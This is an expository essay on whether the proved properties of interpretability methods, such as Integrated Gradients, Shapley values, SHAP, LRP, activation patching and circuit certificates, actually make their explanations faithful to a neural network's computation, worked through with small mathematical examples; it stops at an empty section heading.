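# Do proved properties of interpretability methods make their explanations faithful?

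## What a faithful explanation is, and what can be proved about one

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained neural network produces the outputs it does. Someone who has a network's files can read every number in it, rerun it at will and change any part of it mid-run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a strange paradox that this access brings so little understanding of how the whole network works. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for explaining a network in a form a person can follow, such as a heat map over an image, a diagram of the components that matter, or a few lines of pseudocode. These explanations can look right and still be wrong. Some of the methods come with theorems that seem to protect against this, but how much protection they give depends on what exactly the theorems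 are about.

### Networks and the explanations people give of them

A neural network is a function that takes an input x, such as a sentence coded as numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous list. The last list is the output, and the lists in between are the network's activations. The network's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations vary with the input.

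A language model is a network that predicts the next word of a text. Given "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to ...", it should predict "Juana". This task is called indirect-object identification, since the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that is tiny by today's standards. The mango sentence is shortened from an example in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025). The task is convenient because the answer is a single word, there is one obvious wrong answer (the other name), and a simple rule gives the right one: it is the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one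 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reported 79.7% accuracy for the model in its own run of the task.

A feature attribution explains one of the model's outputs by giving each input feature, such as a word, a number for its contribution to that output. It doesn't describe anything inside the network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe most such methods as dividing the difference in output f(x) − f(x′) among the features of the input x, where x′ is a baseline, a reference input such as all zeros or the average of the data. For the mango sentence, an attribution might give "Juana" a large number and the second "Kristi" a smaller one.

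A circuit, by contrast, is a subset of the network's internal components and connections hypothesised to produce a particular behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for this task has 26 attention heads, components that carry information from one word's position to another. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group of "name movers" copies the remaining name to the output.

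People also explain a network by claiming that it implements an algorithm. For the mango sentence, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with a single intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB, as in "A and B ... A gave it to", or ABBA. The algorithm answers B if the order is ABAB and A otherwise. A claim that the network implements this algorithm needs an alignment map, a function that specifies which parts or directions of the activations stand for the variable. Without one, the claim would be about the task alone, and many algorithms solve the same task. For example, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. A network could add the first two and then the third, the last two and then the first, or all three at once, and the sum would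 be the same.

### What faithfulness means

Much later work takes its definition of faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes gives the model's real reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

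Better performance by users is no evidence that explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight is false. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against asking people to judge faithfulness directly, because anyone who could tell by looking that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

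That leaves open what the "reasoning process" of a function is. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, later found the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete" and recast it as the accurate attribution of causality to the model. Separating two senses of faithfulness removes some of the vagueness. Functional faithfulness is accuracy about how the model's output depends on its input, and mechanistic faithfulness is accuracy about the internal steps that produce that output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw nearly the same distinction. In their terms, an explanation has behavioural faithfulness when it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives closely match the model's own at each layer, over some distribution of data.

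Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses the standard example of sorting programs, which can produce identical outputs with many different algorithms. He also built a small neural network whose one layer computes the absolute value of each input number, using one unit for the positive side and one for the negative. He then trained a transcoder, a replacement layer that has to reproduce the original's output with as few active units as possible, on data in which one input kept recurring. The transcoder developed a unit that fired on that input and produced the memorised answer. The answer was correct, but the original layer does not treat that input specially, so anyone who read the transcoder as an account of the layer would misunderstand how the layer works.

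Many tests in the literature do not account for this gap. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed these tests and found that some rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, functional faithfulness would imply mechanistic faithfulness, but the sorting programs are a counterexample. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) concludes that a measure based only on behaviour must give the same result for two models with the same input-output map, even if their internal structures differ.

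The right standard of faithfulness depends on the type of explanation. An attribution contains no internal steps, so functional faithfulness is the only standard that applies to it. A circuit or an algorithm is a claim about how the model computes its outputs, so matching those outputs establishes only part of its faithfulness.

### Patching

To test a claim about the inside of a network, researchers usually change something there and watch the output. Patching means replacing chosen activations with other values. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activations, then run it on a second prompt but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones. They then measure how far the output has moved towards the answer for the first prompt, and repeat the process for every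 component of interest.

The replacement values can also come from sources other than another prompt. Zero patching sets the activations to zero, which is simple but rather arbitrary, since later layers may depend on a component's usual average level. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. Mean patching substitutes the component's average over a set of inputs. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar and removed the information about which name occurs twice. Resample patching, the version in the recipe above, takes the values from a single other input, often a deliberately corrupted copy of the original.

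What resample patching finds depends on the corruption. Changing the end of the mango sentence to "Juana gave it to ..." changes the right answer from Juana, the first person named, to Kristi, the second. Patching between these two versions picks out components that carry the name or its position. Swapping the names at the start as well gives "Kristi and Juana found a mango. Juana gave it to ..." The answer is still Kristi, but she now comes first, as Juana did in the original, so patching no longer picks out components that carry only the position.

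What patching tests also depends on its direction. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. If either of two components can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, so that component looks irrelevant. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

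Patching also gives circuits an intervention-based faithfulness score. Researchers patch everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output matches the full model's. For the indirect-object task, the usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name, before conversion to probabilities, minus its raw score for the wrong one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure. One advantage is that a component that boosts all names equally doesn't change it. The full GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56, and the 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of that, achieving 87% of the model's performance.

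That 87% measures agreement in output, so it is closer to functional than to mechanistic faithfulness, even though the procedure intervenes inside the network. It also depends on how the patching is done. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the patching procedures of seven studies, found no two alike, and concluded that published scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuits. The aim varies too, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses separate scores for finding a circuit that does the task well and finding one that behaves like the full model.

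### Axioms, consistency conditions and certificates

Guarantees about interpretability methods differ in scope. An axiom is a property that a method has on every model. The completeness axiom, for example, requires that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs on the input x and on a baseline x′. Sarpong and Commey point out that "Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem about that popular attribution method. Nobody has to check it again for a new network or dataset. But a statement that holds for every network can't contain anything specific to one of them.

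A consistency condition concerns one explanation of one network, and researchers test it by intervening on the network. If certain activations hold the ABAB-or-ABBA variable, then copying them from one sentence into another should change the model's answer exactly as changing the variable changes the algorithm's. Pîslar and colleagues measure faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps that come out as predicted. Unlike checking an axiom, these tests can show that an explanation is wrong about the network. But experimenters try only a finite sample of swaps, using an alignment map they have chosen or trained.

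A certificate is a proof, computed for one model and one explanation, that a stated property holds for every input in a stated region, not just for a sample of them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), the explanation is a circuit, and the region consists of all inputs within a distance ε of some chosen examples. A program called a verifier proves that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output throughout the region. Testing individual points could never establish this, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. Hadad and colleagues object to ordinary patching on the same ground: it tries only a few replacement values, and a slightly different value might break the match. But a certificate proves only the stated property, so if that property is agreement in outputs, the circuit may still not be the mechanism the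 network uses.

"Completeness" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean the axiom about sums. In work on circuits, it means that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same components from the circuit and the model and checking that the two still behaved alike. Their 87% circuit failed the hardest version of this test, with gaps of up to 3.09 in logit difference. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that some authors use "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness.

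"Sensitivity" is worse, because one of its meanings is a desirable property and the other is usually a defect. The sensitivity axiom requires a method to give a feature a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. This is the desirable property. *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, by Chen, Subhash and colleagues, uses "sensitivity" for how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, which is usually a defect. "Stability" is a clearer name for the absence of that defect.

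### Entailment and prediction

Whether a proved property makes an explanation faithful involves two questions. The logical question is whether the property entails faithfulness, meaning that every explanation with the property is faithful. One counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. Suppose a model computes f(x₁, x₂) = 10x₁, which ignores x₂, and we explain its output at (1, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0). An attribution of 0 to x₁ and 10 to x₂ satisfies the completeness axiom on this input, because it sums to the difference between the two outputs, but it credits that entire difference to the variable the model ignores.

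Even if a property doesn't guarantee faithfulness, it may still be necessary for it, in which case an explanation without the property is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than its model must lose information, so for every method someone will eventually find an input where it fails. They therefore prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and on which models, tasks and inputs.

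The empirical question is therefore whether explanations that have the property do better in tests than explanations that lack it. The test has to be independent of the property, or the answer is circular. For example, an alignment map trained to maximise interchange intervention accuracy will score well on that measure.

Independent tests of an explanation can disagree. Two common ones measure what happens to the output when only the words named by the explanation remain (sufficiency) and when those words are removed (comprehensiveness). Suppose a model calls a film review negative if it contains "dull" or "tedious", a review contains both, and an explanation names only "dull". If only "dull" remains, the model still calls the review negative, so the explanation gets a perfect result for sufficiency. If "dull" is removed, the model still calls the review negative because of "tedious", so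 the explanation gets the worst possible result for comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the choice between them needs to be justified by how the explanation will be used. Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by working with networks where they already know the answer, because they planted the decisive feature, built the mechanism by hand, or left the weights random so that there was no learned mechanism to find.

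## What the attribution axioms guarantee

For most networks, the correct attribution isn't known, so when an attribution looks strange it is hard to tell why. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned to axioms for this reason in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. In one of their examples, the attribution for a photo of a cabbage butterfly highlights parts of a leaf as well as the insect. Either the method is wrong, or the model really does use leaves to recognise the butterfly. Comparing the highlights with a hand-drawn box around the butterfly can't show which is true, because the box only marks where the butterfly is. Scrambling the highlighted pixels and measuring the drop in the model's score can't show it either, since the score may fall just because the network has never seen anything like the scrambled image.

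Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. An axiom is a requirement on the method alone. If a method provably satisfies an axiom, a strange attribution can't be due to the method violating that axiom, and the model becomes the more likely source of the problem.

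"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" describes a case where this reasoning helped find a flaw in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. The paper's method gave several atoms identical scores even though their neighbours in the molecule differed. An investigation found that the network's architecture forced all atoms of the same type, with the same number of bonds of each type, to contribute identically. This is good evidence for the attribution, since inspecting the architecture confirmed it independently. But the argument only rules out the faults that the axioms cover.

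### The axioms

Let f be a model that takes n input features and outputs one number. Let x be the input, x′ the baseline, and Aᵢ(f) the score a method gives feature i. The main axioms are as follows.

- Completeness: the scores A₁(f) + ... + Aₙ(f) sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity(a): if x and x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then Aᵢ(f) ≠ 0.
- Sensitivity(b), or "dummy": if f does not depend on feature i at all, then Aᵢ(f) = 0.
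- Implementation invariance: if f and g have the same output for every input, then Aᵢ(f) = Aᵢ(g) for every feature, however differently the two networks compute that output.
- Linearity: for any numbers a and b, Aᵢ(af + bg) = aAᵢ(f) + bAᵢ(g).
- Symmetry: if swapping features i and j never changes f, and the two features have equal values in x and equal values in x′, then Aᵢ(f) = Aⱼ(f).

Of the two forms of sensitivity, sensitivity(a) rules out overlooking a feature that matters, and dummy rules out crediting one that doesn't. Dummy therefore excludes the false attribution for 10x₁ that satisfied completeness by crediting x₂. But sensitivity(a) applies only when a single feature differs from the baseline, and dummy applies only when the model ignores a feature on every input. In a typical photo, nearly every pixel differs from the baseline and has some effect, so neither axiom constrains those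 pixels' scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that completeness implies sensitivity(a), because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the whole difference in output. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out that this argument relies on an unstated assumption that features equal to their baseline value get a score of zero, which completeness alone doesn't ensure.

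The argument for implementation invariance is that training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function, and the credit each input receives shouldn't depend on which of those weights training reached. This is reasonable for attributions, which are meant only to be functionally faithful.

### Integrated Gradients

The gradient of f with respect to feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes. A simple attribution method multiplies each feature's value by its gradient. It gives the right answer for a linear model but can fail for other models, as two small examples show.

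The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the attribution is 0 too. This violates sensitivity(a), because the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x′ = 0.

For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), both gradients are 1, so gradient times input gives each feature a score of 1. The scores sum to 2, but the output changes by only 1, which violates completeness.

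Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. It then multiplies this average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as completeness requires. For x₁x₂, the gradient for x₁ at the point (t, t) is t, which averages 1/2 over the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The same is true for x₂, so each feature gets 1/2 and the scores sum to 1.

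To prove completeness in general, let g(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)), so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the IGᵢ on the right.

This proof needs further conditions to cover real networks, which have kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that f is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows that this assumption is too weak, using Cantor's staircase as a counterexample. The staircase is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. The paper proves completeness for functions with a bounded rate of change, as long as f is differentiable at almost every point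 of the path. Common networks meet the first condition, but the path can occasionally violate the second. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

Programs approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), and they advise users to check this. The check can catch numerical errors, but it can't confirm that the split between features is right, because the same proof applies to curved paths, which can divide the total differently. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the function x₁x₂. If the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is a rising curve, the score of x₁ is the area under the curve and the score of x₂ is the area above it within the unit square. The two scores always add up to 1, but changing the curve can give x₁ almost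 any score between 0 and 1.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of that change over all possible orders. In a formula, φᵢ is the sum, over all sets S of features that do not include i, of

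|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The simplest way to make a feature absent is to set it to its baseline value.

With that choice of v, Shapley values satisfy all six axioms, and so does Integrated Gradients, but the two methods can disagree. One example is f = x₁x₂² at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the points (t, t) between the baseline and the input. The gradient there is t² for x₁ and 2t² for x₂, so the features get 1/3 and 2/3. Shapley values average each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be changed from 0 to 1. In either order, the first change leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each feature gets 1/2.

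Shapley values depend only on f at the points where each feature has either its input value or its baseline value. At those points x₁x₂² equals x₁x₂, so the exponent has no effect. Integrated Gradients depends only on the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Both methods describe the function correctly. The Shapley value of 1/2 is the average effect of switching a feature on, and the Integrated Gradients value of 1/3 is the share of x₁ when both features rise together. The axioms don't determine which of these "contribution" should mean.

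Researchers' intuitions differ about whether Integrated Gradients or Shapley values divide credit better. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit, while Shapley values split it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, call the equal split naive given the structure of the function. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller feature all along the line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values again split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues describe preferring either result in this example as "somewhat subjective".

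*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a version of Shapley values for machine learning. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the known values of the features in S. The scores therefore sum to f(x) minus the model's average output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also require missingness, which gives features absent from the input a score of zero, and consistency. Consistency means that the score of feature i must not fall if the model changes so that switching on i has at least as large an effect as before, whatever other features are present. For a given way of making features absent, Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only scores with all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates this uniqueness theorem.

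SHAP scores depend on how features are made absent. Suppose that in the data x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. The model is 10x₁, and the input is (1, 1). With no features known, the expected output is 5. Learning either feature reveals the other, so the expected output rises to 10. SHAP's definition gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 2.5 each, though the model ignores x₂. This violates dummy, which is not one of SHAP's three properties. If absent features instead take values drawn independently of the known ones, x₁ gets 5 and x₂ gets 0. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations but often assume independence when estimating them, so a software package's "SHAP values" may measure something different from what the definition describes.

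Computing exact Shapley values is also infeasible for large inputs. An image with 10,000 pixels has 10,000! possible orders of its pixels, so software has to estimate the values from samples. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's estimators, estimates them by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs with different sets of features present.

### Relevance conservation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output f(x) as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions to its activation. If unit i has activation xᵢ and the weight from i to j is wᵢⱼ, then i contributes xᵢwᵢⱼ to j, and its share of j's relevance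 is xᵢwᵢⱼ divided by the sum of all contributions to j. A small constant ε in the denominator prevents division by zero.

When ε is negligible, the shares sum to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance and the scores of the input features sum to f(x). This property, called relevance conservation, resembles completeness with a baseline where the output is zero. It seems stronger because it holds at every layer, but it doesn't guarantee that each unit's relevance is distributed correctly.

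AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers (the architecture of GPT-2 and most other language models), divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. You et al. apply this rule to x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes x₁x₂ first and then multiplies by x₃, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x₂x₃ first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Both sets of scores sum to 24, so relevance conservation holds, but implementation invariance fails because the same function receives different scores. You et al. then built two small attention networks without the usual softmax step, differing only in the order of multiplication, and confirmed that LRP gives them different attributions.

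Sundararajan and colleagues had already found a violation in ordinary LRP and in DeepLIFT, a related method. They used the networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which always have equal outputs. LRP's scores depend on the order of the steps, so one could defend them as information about the mechanism, but they are scores for input features and don't show the reader what that order is.

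### Uniqueness theorems and their gaps

If only one method satisfied a set of reasonable axioms, anyone who accepted the axioms would have to accept the method. Sundararajan and colleagues made this argument for Integrated Gradients. They first claimed that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They then claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. But they acknowledged that averages over several paths, including Shapley values, satisfy the axioms too.

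Lundstrom and colleagues found that the claim about path methods is false as stated. The claim relies on a theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a project. In that setting, extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. But a neural network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. This allows methods that Friedman's setting excludes, including those that use paths that double back.

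For the function x₁x₂, a path can start at (0, 0), go once anticlockwise around the unit square, and then follow the bottom and right edges to (1, 1). Integrating the gradients along this path gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. The scores sum to 1, and a method based on such paths satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. But x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output in the square.

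To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative score if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. They proved that the remaining methods are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never double back. This family is infinite and includes Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline.

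Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the claim about symmetry. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. They constructed a path method that satisfies symmetry but follows a curved path in all other cases. They call this counterexample artificial and see no reason to use it instead of a straight line, but that preference rests on simplicity, which is not one of the axioms.

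Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later gave several correct sets of conditions that uniquely identify Integrated Gradients. The first set applies only to methods that use a single path that never doubles back. The third also requires non-decreasing positivity if the network contains ReLUs, and the fourth applies only to smooth functions.

| Conditions | What the distinctive condition requires |
|---|---|
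| Single path, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores unchanged |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features, the scores (with a zero baseline) are proportional to the features' values |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | If f never rises faster in feature i than g does in feature j, then i's score per unit of change for f is no higher than j's for g |
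| Rule for products of powers, continuity | Features in a product share the credit according to their exponents |

These theorems are correct, but people can still dispute their distinctive conditions. Someone who thinks x₁ and x₂ deserve equal credit for x₁x₂² will reject the rule about exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves say that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt there is a single best attribution method.

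The same point explains how SHAP can also have a uniqueness theorem. Consistency compares models only by how their outputs change when features are switched on and off. For the input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, these changes are identical for x₁x₂ and x₁x₂², so consistency requires identical scores. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1/2 for the first model and 1/3 for the second, so it violates consistency, just as Shapley values violate the rule about exponents.

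Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved a limit on how much methods that satisfy the shared axioms can differ on smooth models. Under completeness, dummy and linearity, the scores equal the gradient times (x − x′) plus a remainder. If the method also responds only gradually to changes in the model, the remainder is at most a constant times the number of features times the model's maximum curvature. For a linear model the remainder is zero, so all such methods agree. Taimeskhanov and Garreau see this result as evidence that the axioms are too restrictive, because they keep every method close to gradient times input, and every method may therefore share its flaws. But the limit is loose for a large, strongly curved network, where the axioms look too permissive instead.

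### The choice of baseline

Each axiom that mentions a baseline holds for any baseline the user picks, so these axioms give no reason to choose one baseline over another. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2 if the baseline is (0, 0). If the baseline is (1, 0), the output still changes by 1, but x₂ gets all the credit because x₁ is the same in the baseline and the input.

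Integrated Gradients includes the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′, so with a black baseline every black pixel in an image gets a score of zero. Those pixels may matter most, as in Lundstrom and colleagues' example of a model recognising a blackbird. One remedy is to average the results for a black and a white baseline. Another is to average over baselines drawn from the training data, in which case the scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over those baselines.

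Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. A near-zero output isn't enough, because someone could alter a photo of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photo were the baseline, the attributions might reflect its peculiarities. For text they use a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any actual text. They justify this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero.

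Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed how easily a baseline's meaning can change. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits from pixels coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. To compensate for this shift, m, they changed only the first layer's constants, from b to b − w·m, where w is the layer's weights. The two networks have the same gradients and outputs for corresponding images, and both are 98.3% accurate. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attributions should match too, a requirement they call input invariance.

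Plain gradients meet this requirement. Gradient times input doesn't, since it multiplies the same gradients by different pixel values. LRP fails in its usual form. Integrated Gradients fails with a baseline of all zeros but passes with a black image, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as the lowest pixel value in the data. When they added a checkerboard pattern to every image, Integrated Gradients failed even with the black baseline. They also designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat to make the cat appear in the gradient-times-input attribution for a digit.

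Implementation invariance doesn't apply here, because the two networks take differently coded inputs and so aren't the same function. Integrated Gradients gives different scores because an all-zeros baseline is a black image in the original coding but a white one in the shifted coding. If the baseline shifts along with the input, the scores stay the same, as affine scale invariance guarantees. The formula is therefore sound, but a rule such as "use all zeros" can change which image the input is compared with, without any warning.

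### Infidelity and stability

Completeness checks an attribution against a single change to the input, the change from x all the way to x′. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, generalised this check to many changes. Let Φ be an attribution that gives each feature a score per unit of change, and let I be a random change to subtract from the input. The infidelity of Φ is the average of

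(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

Here I·Φ is the drop in output predicted from the attribution, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. If I is always x − x′, an attribution has the lowest possible infidelity exactly when its scores, multiplied by the distances the features moved, satisfy completeness.

The test becomes stricter when it includes more changes to the input. For the model 10x₁ at (1, 1), the false attribution (0, 10) has no error if the test only sets both features to zero. Setting x₁ alone to zero gives a predicted drop of 0 and an actual drop of 10, so the squared error is 100. The true attribution (10, 0) has no error in either case.

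Low infidelity can conflict with completeness, however. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), setting x₁, x₂ or both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. An attribution with no error would need two scores that each equal 1 and also sum to 1, which is impossible. If the three changes are equally likely, the scores with the lowest infidelity are 2/3 each, but they sum to 4/3 and so violate completeness. Separate scores are limited in what they can express about features that interact.

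The result also depends on which changes the user chooses. Yeh and colleagues proved that the plain gradient scores best for tiny changes to one feature at a time, and that Shapley values score best for a particular weighting of sets of features. In their experiments, the explanations optimised for the changes in the test had the lowest infidelity. A low score therefore supports functional faithfulness only for the chosen kinds of change. Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order from sufficiency or from comprehensiveness.

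Yeh and colleagues also measure instability as the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most a distance r. A method that gives every input the same explanation is perfectly stable but useless, so stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness. An unstable explanation may even be accurate if the model itself changes sharply near the input. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that Integrated Gradients explanations can change arbitrarily fast as the input changes if the network contains ReLUs, but not if the network's gradient changes at a bounded rate.

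Smoothing makes an explanation more stable by averaging it over nearby inputs. SmoothGrad, a popular version, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting explanations. Yeh and colleagues proved that smoothing can also lower infidelity, although one might expect averaging to blur accurate detail and raise it. The infidelity of the smoothed explanation is at most C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) times the average infidelity of the original explanations in the neighbourhood, so smoothing lowers infidelity below that average when this factor is less than 1.

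C₁ is small if the model's response to the changes varies little between neighbouring inputs, relative to the errors in those inputs' explanations. C₂ is never more than 1, and it is small if the neighbours' errors point in different directions and cancel. The theorem guarantees an improvement on the neighbourhood average if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. For example, if C₁ is 0.01, C₂ must be below 0.8. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, but the bound makes sense only for C₁ below 1/4, since otherwise its denominator, 1 − 2√C₁, is zero or negative. Smoothing therefore helps when the neighbouring explanations are scattered around the right answer for a smoother model, but it has little effect on an error they all share.

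In their experiments on handwritten digits, smoothing cut the instability of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For Integrated Gradients, instability fell from 0.77 to 0.22 and infidelity from 2.75 to 1.52. The gains were smaller on the colour photos in CIFAR-10, where smoothing gradient-times-input left instability at 1.15 and lowered infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94. Smoothing also doesn't repair a badly chosen baseline. Kindermans and colleagues found that smoothed Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros still gave different attributions when they shifted the input.

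## Theorems on what the attribution axioms leave open

A loan applicant might use attribution scores to learn whether a higher income would improve their chances, and a radiologist might use them to check whether a model that reads X-rays reacts to a watermark on the image. Both questions are about how the output would change if one feature moved slightly from its current value. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness and linearity don't guarantee an answer to either question, however the user interprets the scores.

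### Inferring a model's behaviour from its scores

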